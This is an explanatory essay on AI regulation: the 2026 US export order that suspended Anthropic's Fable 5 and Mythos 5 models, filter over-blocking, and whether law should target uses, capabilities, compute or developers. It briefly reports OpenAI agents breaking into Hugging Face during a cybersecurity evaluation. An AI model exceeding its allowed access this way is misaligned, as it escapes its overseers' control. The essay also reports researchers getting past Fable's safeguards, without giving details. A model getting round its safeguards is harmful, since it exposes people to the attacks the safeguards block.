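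Companies and regulators also face different pressures. Over-inclusion hurts Anthropic directly, since annoyed customers complain in public and may switch to a rival, but Anthropic would bear only a tiny share of the losses from a pandemic. A company is therefore likely to fix wrongful blocks quickly and to be tempted to loosen a filter too far. A regulator is more likely to block too much, because the public will blame it for an attack but will rarely hear about a drug that a laboratory didn't develop.

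If Fable blocks a biologist's request, the biologist can ask another company's model, so Anthropic's mistakes do less harm than the same mistakes in a law that binds every provider. But the operator of the chikungunya service could switch models just as easily. A law could make every company it covers block the same requests, whether or not they wanted to. Anthropic's blocks were voluntary, as Gounder pointed out, and the company can drop them as quickly as it redrew them.

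## What did the June 2026 order against two named models stop?

Three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off in response to a US government order. Unlike the biology filter, the order was compulsory. It also named the AI models it covered, so nobody had to work out which ones they were. But many people lost access even though the order's wording did not apply to them.

### From release to withdrawal

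Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was available to the public, with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organisations access so they can find and fix software flaws.

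*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from the accounts of people on several sides. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the company they had found a way past Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times 2026, reposting Bloomberg's report). Export law counts anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer working in Texas but not her American colleague. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both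 models down for everyone that night.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again. His letter didn't mention Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he kept the right to change the list of institutions "at any time".

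On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three Anthropic commitments in his letter: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but the letter sets no criteria for deciding either.

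### A precise target and a very broad effect

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to American chip firms about specific customers in China. Under the regulation Lutnick cited, officials review licence applications with a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement is close to a ban.

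A letter like this has to specify both an item and the people who may not have it. Lutnick's letter identified the item exactly by naming two products, whereas the supercomputer limit had needed a formula and constant updating. But it barred more than nine-tenths of the world's population from having the models without a licence.

The regulation itself is much narrower. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the department act when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia and a few other countries. Lutnick cited that risk in his letter, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thinks the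 models' reported hacking abilities gave the worry some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner regardless of country.

The order as written did nothing to stop a Chinese intelligence officer from borrowing an American's account. That weakens one possible defense of its breadth, which is that the same officer could open an account through a company in Singapore.

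The order's other weakness was that Anthropic couldn't apply it. Nationality is a definite fact, but Anthropic's records didn't contain it, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for getting it wrong. Shutting everyone out was the only safe way to comply that evening. The list of 26 June worked better because Anthropic could check whether a customer was on it.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

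The order also rested on the assumption that a foreigner who types a question into Fable receives an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things export law might control: a model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

The model's weights (its parameters) are the clearest case of exportable technology, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them.

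The models' answers are harder to classify. Export regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone make.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The dispute over access is about whether a model's reply "releases" the model. The user never sees the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House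 of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

The department's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a foreign laboratory copies some of the technology into its own model. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing object code doesn't count as a release despite that risk, a chat session probably doesn't count as one just because distillation is possible.

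Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but the department's critics have the stronger argument on access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later without settling the question. Mayer Brown warns that if remote access counts as an export, the department could use the same reasoning against many other cloud products.

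### Who lost access

Americans lost access to Fable, although the order's purpose gave no reason to cut them off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Most of them could go back to older Claude models, which limited their loss.

The loss to allies is a clearer mistake. Several weeks before the order, according to Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them overseas. The order then cut off organisations that the same government had just cleared. Officials had a reason to distrust the list by then. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly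 cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. Even if officials were right about the South Korean company, they could have suspended the additions and let the approved 111 keep their access.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees until it was eased on 26 June. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could keep some of the researchers best able to fix the problem away from the model.

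Security professionals objected most publicly. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, published an open letter called "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", which more than 80 people had signed by the next day. According to SC Media, the letter argued that models like Mythos are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. It described what the Amazon researchers had got from Fable as ordinary code review, which defenders need. The signatories aren't neutral, because their industry uses and sells such tools, but they would also have to deal with the attacks.

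### What the order left alone

Anthropic tested weaker models on the Amazon findings and reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The order covered none of these models, and the US government probably could not have recalled a Chinese model.

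These results come from Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from them. The open letter lends them some support by making a similar claim about other models, but the government has published no tests of its own. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre did examine Fable's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Suppose Anthropic is right about the other models. Whether the order was under-inclusive depends on its purpose. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do from controlling it simply because it has a sensitive ability. If officials wanted to deny spies the particular help described in the Amazon report, the order missed at least eight other sources of it.

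But officials may have worried more about the other capabilities behind the filter. Fable is Mythos with safeguards, so a gap that exposes something trivial might lead someone to a larger one. GPT-5.5 and Kimi aren't built on Mythos, so an order meant to address this risk didn't need to cover them. Stamos himself, quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), said that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks.

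Anthropic says the reported method only got past its filter for requests that were very likely harmless, which the filter blocks as a precaution. It also says nobody had found a "universal" method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. If so, the Amazon report gave little evidence about the more dangerous abilities. However, Anthropic expects someone to find a universal method eventually.

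### The case for acting fast

The administration says it tried persuasion first. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior White House official, quoted by IAPP, called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

People close to Anthropic give a different account of that day. One told Herrera and Nolan that the warning was unexpected and came with a 90-minute deadline. Another told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Neither side has published records that would settle the dispute, and the two sides could have understood several hours of tense phone calls differently, one as begging and the other as an ultimatum. A commentary in Lawfare blames Anthropic for not taking the officials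 seriously.

Whoever is right about the phone calls, there was a good argument for speed. Fable was already public, and Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to release without safeguards. Hoefer points out that a government can't take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. If leaving a serious gap open would be far worse than a needless shutdown, even a small chance that the gap is serious justifies a shutdown under the expected-cost test. On the evening of 12 June, an official with a credible report from Amazon could reasonably have thought there was such a chance.

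The argument weakened as the days passed. The shutdown did more harm the longer it lasted, testers were learning more about the report, and Anthropic was training a filter against the specific method, so the alternative to a shutdown was now a repaired Fable. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that one official also gave a reason largely unrelated to repairs. The official said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. That could justify a longer shutdown, but it would apply to any model with similar abilities.

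### Three kinds of mistake

A bad line, bad evidence and a bad procedure can each produce the wrong result, and the June order helps distinguish them. If the Amazon report had been as serious as officials feared, stopping access quickly would have been right. But however strong the evidence, a line based on nationality would still have exempted American criminals and cut off approved allies.

If eight other models gave the same help, and the report revealed nothing about Mythos's more dangerous abilities, the order would have achieved very little even if it had excluded only hostile intelligence services. The mistake would lie in the evidence behind the order. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials also insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, considers this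 standard of proof unattainable and possibly incompatible with having useful frontier models at all. Applied to every company, it would ban harmless and dangerous models alike.

The procedure made the other mistakes harder to catch. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The order had no end date and did not provide for a hearing. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the worrying ability was unique to these models and what would get the order lifted (letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Ten days before the order, the president had signed an executive order on AI that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Amodei had just proposed letting the government block dangerous models, but with protection against arbitrary decisions.

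The order most clearly stopped the method in the Amazon report. Anthropic says its new filter blocks that method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

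## Should the law aim at uses, capabilities, models or developers?

The June order covered two products that officials could name. A legislature writing rules for models that don't exist yet has to describe what it covers instead. It can describe what people do with AI, what a model can do, how much computing went into the model, or who built it.

### The case for regulating uses

In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare a Ford F-150 pickup with a small Fiat. The Ford is much more powerful, but an F-150 driven carefully down a narrow street at 10 miles per hour is less dangerous than a Fiat driven by an inexperienced teenager at 90. Traffic law sets the same speed limit for both. Similarly, Frazier and Reddie want AI governance to consider where people use a model and whether its training data suits that use. For example, a model trained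 on North American hospital records may fail in a rural African clinic, however much compute its developer used.

A law that covers only frontier models can miss systems that do serious harm. Van der Geest's *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025) describes how the Dutch tax agency looked for benefits fraud with a simple program that scored people on features such as dual nationality and income. Its false accusations led to unjust debts, broken families and suicides. The program needed so little computing that no threshold for frontier models would have covered it.

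*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why rules for general-purpose models keep relying on compute. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and check software for errors, and each use carries different risks. A rule for the whole model has to be based on what those uses share, which is mostly technical features such as size.

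They also warn that companies can avoid a technical rule without removing the danger. When the EU restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed companies turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be at least as risky.

The comparison with cars works less well for extreme harms. Police can see a speeding car, and even a terrible crash kills a limited number of people. Traffic law also depends partly on the vehicle, since drivers of the heaviest lorries need a special licence. Frazier and Reddie accept that high compute could trigger a closer look at a model's data and intended uses.

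### Why a use ban may come too late

A use ban applies only once someone commits the banned act. By then, thousands of people may have downloaded the model, and nobody can recall it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, add that courts need a defendant they can identify and reach, which rules out many foreign agents and anonymous users. Punishment is also unlikely to deter someone planning a mass murder, who already faces life in prison. A rule for developers can apply earlier, and fixing a flaw in one model can protect every product built on it.

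Rules aimed at uses can be badly over-inclusive too. In 2025 Texas considered HB 1709, a bill that would have required companies to write impact assessments for AI that materially affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that because a social network's algorithm determines who sees a job advert, an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job there.

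Wang and colleagues accept technical rules as a last resort, and only if regulating the use is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule does more good than harm. They think catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI can justify acting in advance. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether technical rules should be the normal way to regulate AI, and less about bioweapons.

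A capability ban targets catastrophic risks directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that it would reward companies for not testing their models. A company that found its model could help make a weapon would lose the product, while a rival that never ran the test could keep selling. Governments still learn much of what they know about dangerous capabilities from developers' own research, so discouraging that research could make everyone less safe. Compulsory outside testing would reduce the problem, but testers would still have to measure how much a model helps people cause harm, which is slow and often inconclusive.

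### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI developers as companies. Ball is the former White House adviser who later called Fable's hidden limits "secret sabotage", and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their illustrative trigger applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Only work on models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks counts towards the total. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

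Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers, because these companies constantly alter their models and the software around them. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. But a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank.

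Aiming the law at developers avoids having to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. A company could report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in the systems it is training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between. Its duties could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a spy stealing a valuable training method, or a hundred small models working as a team. They could also cover two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a very capable agent that knows little biology and a weaker model that knows a great deal about it.

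In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Because this happened in testing, a rule about what customers may do with AI would not have prevented it. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to respond by adding rules on containing models to a federal bill.

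Companies might try to escape a spending test by dividing the work among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. They add that evasion would be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

### Revenue or spending

California's SB 53 tests both the model and the company. Its strictest duties depend on the 10^26 FLOP threshold and on whether the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The revenue of affiliated companies counts too, according to the National Law Review. New York's original law identified large developers by compute, but its 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Cybersecurity Dive reported the same revenue threshold in a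 federal draft in June 2026.

Subramanyam wants to amend the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced in July 2026, that bill instead has separate tests for revenue and spending, and a developer must meet both.

| Trigger | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Not required | Not required | Over $1 billion last year, or planned this year |
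| SB 53, large developer | Required | Over $500 million last year | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Required | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Required | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months |

Two hypothetical companies show how much these choices matter. A start-up raises $3 billion and spends half of it in a year training a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test covers it, but it isn't a large developer under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act because it has no revenue yet. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales spends $200 million training one model above 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 covers the chain as a large developer, but the other tests don't because it spends too little on AI.

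Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the bill passed, criticises the revenue test because about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, and most of them have nothing to do with building AI. The article also objects that a model with dangerous capabilities is no safer because a small developer built it. It accepts that sparing small firms has a practical case, since compliance is expensive and could protect the biggest companies from competition. California's legislators first set the threshold at $100 million and raised it to answer opponents of the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

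SB 53 places some duties on small developers above the compute threshold, but Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the law's duties apply only to large developers. In New York, firms that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

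The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Raising them could exempt harmless developers as training gets cheaper. But if better algorithms let a small company below the thresholds build something dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the same gap in their proposal. If models well behind the frontier could help people make bioweapons, a rule that covers only the biggest companies would miss many of those models. They suggest a separate rule for smaller developers if there are few enough to supervise. Otherwise, governments might restrict who may possess such models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They admit they have no very good answer, though they strongly favour investing in defences.

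### Six cases

A fixed set of cases makes the four approaches easier to compare. Suppose a legislature is choosing among these rules:

- **Use ban:** nobody may use AI to prepare an attack on people or computers.
- **Capability ban:** nobody may supply a model that substantially helps people make biological or chemical weapons or break into computers.
- **Compute threshold:** the developer of any model above 10^26 FLOP has safety duties.
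- **Entity test:** any company that spends over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI has safety duties.

The laboratory and the security team in the table use a leading company's newest model, which has the abilities the capability ban covers. The poisoner uses an ordinary chatbot.

| Case | Should the law step in? | Use ban | Capability ban | Compute threshold | Entity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
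| A vaccine laboratory studies a dangerous virus | No | Leaves it alone | Takes away its best model | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| A security team attacks its employer's software to find flaws | No | Leaves it alone | Takes away its best model | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| A would-be poisoner asks a general chatbot for advice | Yes | Applies, often too late | Misses him | No direct effect | No direct effect |
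| A small biology model can design new toxins | Yes, at least to test it | Waits for misuse | Stops it, if the ban covers help to experts | Misses it | Misses it |
| A small firm releases a capable open-weight model trained below the threshold | Yes | Waits for misuse | Stops it, if tests find the danger in time | Misses it | Misses it |
| A large weather model only makes forecasts | No | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Catches it | Leaves it alone |

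The use ban works best for the laboratory and the security team. The security team has its employer's permission, which an intruder lacks even if both type the same commands. A capability ban can't depend on that difference because it applies before anyone has asked the model to do anything.

A law with "no direct effect" on a laboratory can still lead to over-inclusion. A developer with a legal duty to reduce biological risks might block virology altogether, much as Anthropic did voluntarily with Fable. The law's wording would then be narrow, but the company's filter would block legitimate research. The same filter might also stop the poisoner, which is the main way a duty on developers could affect him.

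Most proposals for frontier AI deliberately exclude small-scale crimes such as a single poisoning. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The FRONTIER Act also excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. Someone who wants to kill a relative with a well-known poison needs little help from AI, and the crime falls outside both definitions. Poisoning is already illegal, so banning the use of AI for it adds little deterrence, and police may learn about the plan only after the victim falls ill.

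The small biology model shows how much a capability ban depends on its wording. A ban that covers only help to novices could miss a tool whose output only scientists can understand. Extending the ban to cover help to experts could also take a useful design tool away from the vaccine laboratory.

A small firm trained the open-weight model in the table with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the price implied by New York's original law, the computing cost about $9 million, less than 1% of the entity test's $1 billion trigger. A company could train nine models right at California's threshold in one year for $900 million and stay below that trigger if its other costs were low. Of the four rules, only the capability ban could stop the small firm's model before release.

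Wang and colleagues worry that compute thresholds will burden climate research, as do Frazier and Reddie. Neither article names a climate model anywhere near 10^26 FLOP, so the concern is still partly hypothetical. California's SB 53 also addresses it by requiring that a model be "designed for generality of output" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), which excludes forecasting models. But the same requirement excludes a model built only to design toxins.

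The tests shouldn't be ranked by counting their errors in the table, because an unnecessary duty is much less of a burden than an unnecessary ban. The set of cases also contains no accident inside a large developer, such as the Hugging Face break-in, where the entity test has its biggest advantage.

### Which harms a use ban can handle

A use ban tends to work well when harms are visible, happen often and can be put right. If an employer's software keeps rejecting qualified applicants over fifty, a regulator that receives enough complaints can examine the results, order the employer to stop and get compensation for the people it turned away. The ban doesn't have to prevent the first case, because early cases help officials protect later applicants.

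None of this works for a rare, concealed and irreversible harm such as an engineered pandemic. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore favour prevention more strongly when a harm is fast or permanent, but they warn that lawmakers must then predict the harm and are likely to forbid too much.

Sexual deepfakes are a serious problem for this distinction. They are visible and very common, so a use ban ought to work well against them. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all American states have banned them, and a federal law makes platforms remove them on request. Yet Grok's users made thousands of sexual images in two days in January 2026. Wang and colleagues think this may call for a technical rule, such as requiring image generators to have filters, because people can do the damage instantly, cheaply and on a huge scale.

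A defender of the distinction could fairly reply that deepfakes fail the third condition, because nobody can take back a picture once strangers have copied it. But permanent damage doesn't always call for a rule about models. The Dutch families couldn't undo what happened to them either, and a rule about how governments may use automated scoring would have fitted their case far better than a compute threshold.

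The Dutch case differs from the deepfakes mainly in who did the harm. A court can order a tax agency to stop using a program, and the agency can't easily hide or move abroad. Grok's users were numerous, and many were hard to trace. A use ban therefore works best against an institution that officials can find and that has something to lose, even if some of the harm is permanent. It is much weaker against anonymous people, even when everyone can see the results. Rare and concealed harms are also difficult for a use ban, partly because the culprit may stay hidden until the damage is done.

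When a use ban can't reach the culprit in time, the law can still intervene without restricting the model. Wang and colleagues suggest tracing a harm from the first idea to the final act and looking for steps that are hard to complete. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as advice. The law can require checks on buyers, such as DNA screening, without restricting the vaccine laboratory's software. But AI could weaken those checks, for example by finding a way to make a weapon from uncontrolled ingredients. In that case, restricting the model might be one of the few ways left to stop the attack.

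## How can a rule be drafted to fail less often?

A legislature that restricts AI models can reduce errors by choosing its wording carefully. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious attempts in Congress by early December 2026. Each bill would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system for testing advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills combine drafting devices that lawmakers already use for pollution, tax and germ weapons. Nearly all of these devices reduce over-inclusion by accepting more under-inclusion, or the reverse.

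### A cheap filter before an expensive test

A regulator can use an easily checked fact, usually training compute, to choose which models to test, and then restrict only the models that do badly. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act used its thresholds this way, with independent assessors examining the developers above them. A press release from the office of Congressman Obernolte, one of the bill's two original sponsors, quotes a supporter who liked the bill because small innovators could build products "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

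Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and ten are dangerous. A test detects 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. If the regulator tests all 1,000, it catches nine dangerous models and wrongly restricts 99 harmless ones. If it tests only the 50 models above a compute threshold, nine of which are dangerous, it catches about eight and wrongly restricts about four. Using the threshold requires 950 fewer tests and wrongly restricts about 95 fewer models, but it lets roughly one more dangerous model through.

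Leaving aside the cost of testing, the filter is a mistake only if missing a dangerous model is more than about 100 times worse than wrongly restricting a harmless one. That might well be true for biological weapons, so the regulator also needs a way to restrict dangerous models below the threshold.

### A presumption the developer can rebut

The EU's AI Act can cover those models and can also exempt harmless models above its compute threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission, but the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't convinced, the model is still classified as having systemic risk, and the duties attached to that classification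 still apply.

This could correct obvious over-inclusion, such as the video generators above the EU's line. The developer knows its model best, so it makes sense to have it do the work. But that knowledge also lets it leave out unfavorable test results, and an understaffed regulator may accept a weak case.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists what the Commission should consider, including test results, the number of parameters and how many businesses use the model. This power could cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, which matched Llama 3.1 405B with a third of the threshold's compute. It also makes the rule less predictable, since a small developer can no longer be sure how its model will be classified just by counting operations. A developer whose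 model is designated can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new reasons.

Rebutting the presumption causes little disruption in the EU because the model can stay on the market while the developer and regulators argue. If the same presumption led to a ban, the public would go without the model until regulators had reviewed the rebuttal.

### A line that moves with the frontier

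A law can also define its target by comparison with other models. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The figure of 10^25 is only a stand-in for that comparison.

A threshold that rises with the largest training run prevents the growing number of covered models that Epoch AI forecasts for fixed thresholds. Suppose a law covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. When Grok 3 came out in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25. If the largest runs grow by a factor of 4.6 a year, the threshold reaches 2.1 × 10^26 after one year and 9.7 × 10^26 after two, when the law no longer covers Grok 3.

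That is fine if the law is meant to give early warning of new abilities, but it is a bad mistake if the law is meant to keep weapons help away from the public, because Grok 3 can still do everything it could do two years earlier. Officials also need to know how much compute the leading companies used to do the calculation, and those companies have stopped publishing the inputs.

### Letting officials update the line

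If neither a fixed nor a moving line will stay accurate, a legislature can have officials review it or let them change it. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department can only make recommendations, so any change needs a new law. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's compute threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months.

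*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma that makes updating rules attractive. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later rules can use. A 2025 Senate bill, S.2938, would link evidence-gathering and rulemaking more closely. According to its text on Congress.wiki, officials would test advanced systems and recommend standards and licensing requirements based on the results.

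Unlike most of these devices, updating a rule can reduce both over-inclusion and under-inclusion. It can also make either one worse if the officials judge badly or listen mainly to one side.

### Purpose and anti-avoidance clauses

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 doesn't list forbidden germs, but bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". A vaccine maker can therefore keep a dangerous virus, and the ban covers pathogens that didn't exist when it was written. In theory this makes far fewer errors than any list could. But someone has to find out what a laboratory is for, and the convention created no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and still ran a secret biological weapons program, Biopreparat.

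An anti-avoidance clause targets people who obey a rule's words to defeat its purpose. Since 2013, British law has let the tax authority cancel the benefit of a tax scheme that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, after an independent panel gives its opinion. With a similar clause in the 2022 chip controls, US officials could have blocked Nvidia's A800 without first rewriting the technical limits. Schauer worried that an official who extends a rule seems to be legislating, but with an anti-avoidance clause the legislature has asked for the extension. However, Nvidia could no longer have known from the limits alone what it was free to sell.

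Narrower clauses preserve more of that certainty. A draft statute by Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model or substantially modifies its weights as the developer of the new version, so a company can't escape its duties by starting from someone else's model. The clause would also count a student who adapts an open-weight model for a class as a developer, so it needs to be paired with a size test.

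### Licensed access for vetted users

American law has long licensed access to dangerous germs. Laboratories must register with the government to keep the most dangerous ones, and their staff must pass a security check before handling them. A similar licence for AI would let a vaccine researcher use a model that the public can't, much as Anthropic's programme for verified biologists does.

Licensing may add a new error by giving access to a trusted insider who misuses it. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Licensing also works only while the model stays on its developer's servers. Once a licensed user has a copy of the weights, the government has to trust everyone who might obtain the copy.

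### A minimum level of harm

A harm floor stops officials from using emergency powers over small dangers. Anthropic put one in a draft federal bill that it showed to members of Congress, and Politico obtained a copy in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

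A minimum harm threshold would keep officials from shutting down a useful chatbot just because one poisoner used it, but it could miss harm that accumulates through many small incidents. A thousand break-ins costing $5 million each do $5 billion of damage, but none comes near the threshold if officials must judge each one separately, as SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk would require.

The floor also doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, twenty times the floor, but a court might not call the risk "imminent". The court would readily call a near-certain attack imminent, but the government couldn't act under this power if the attack would hurt only 40 people.

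### Time limits, reasons and appeal

Some provisions make a mistake easier to undo, though they don't prevent it. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can order a polluter to stop if there is an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health and a lawsuit would be too slow. The order takes effect at once but lapses after 60 days unless the agency has gone to court by then.

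If the June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos had carried the same limit, the Commerce Department would have had to put its evidence in writing and take it to a judge by 11 August. But a harmful model could return if the agency missed its deadline or couldn't reveal secret evidence in court.

A right of appeal is also worth little to a company that can't find out what the rule is. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration had not released the framework behind its new system for reviewing models, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

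### What the bills of late 2026 would do

Besides the three bills in Congress, two model bills were circulating, one from Anthropic and one from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys systems that could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright.

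| Proposal | Who tests the model | What can keep it off the market |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failing federal safety standards, or a finding by the Commerce Secretary that it seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lack of government approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A government decision to block it as dangerous |
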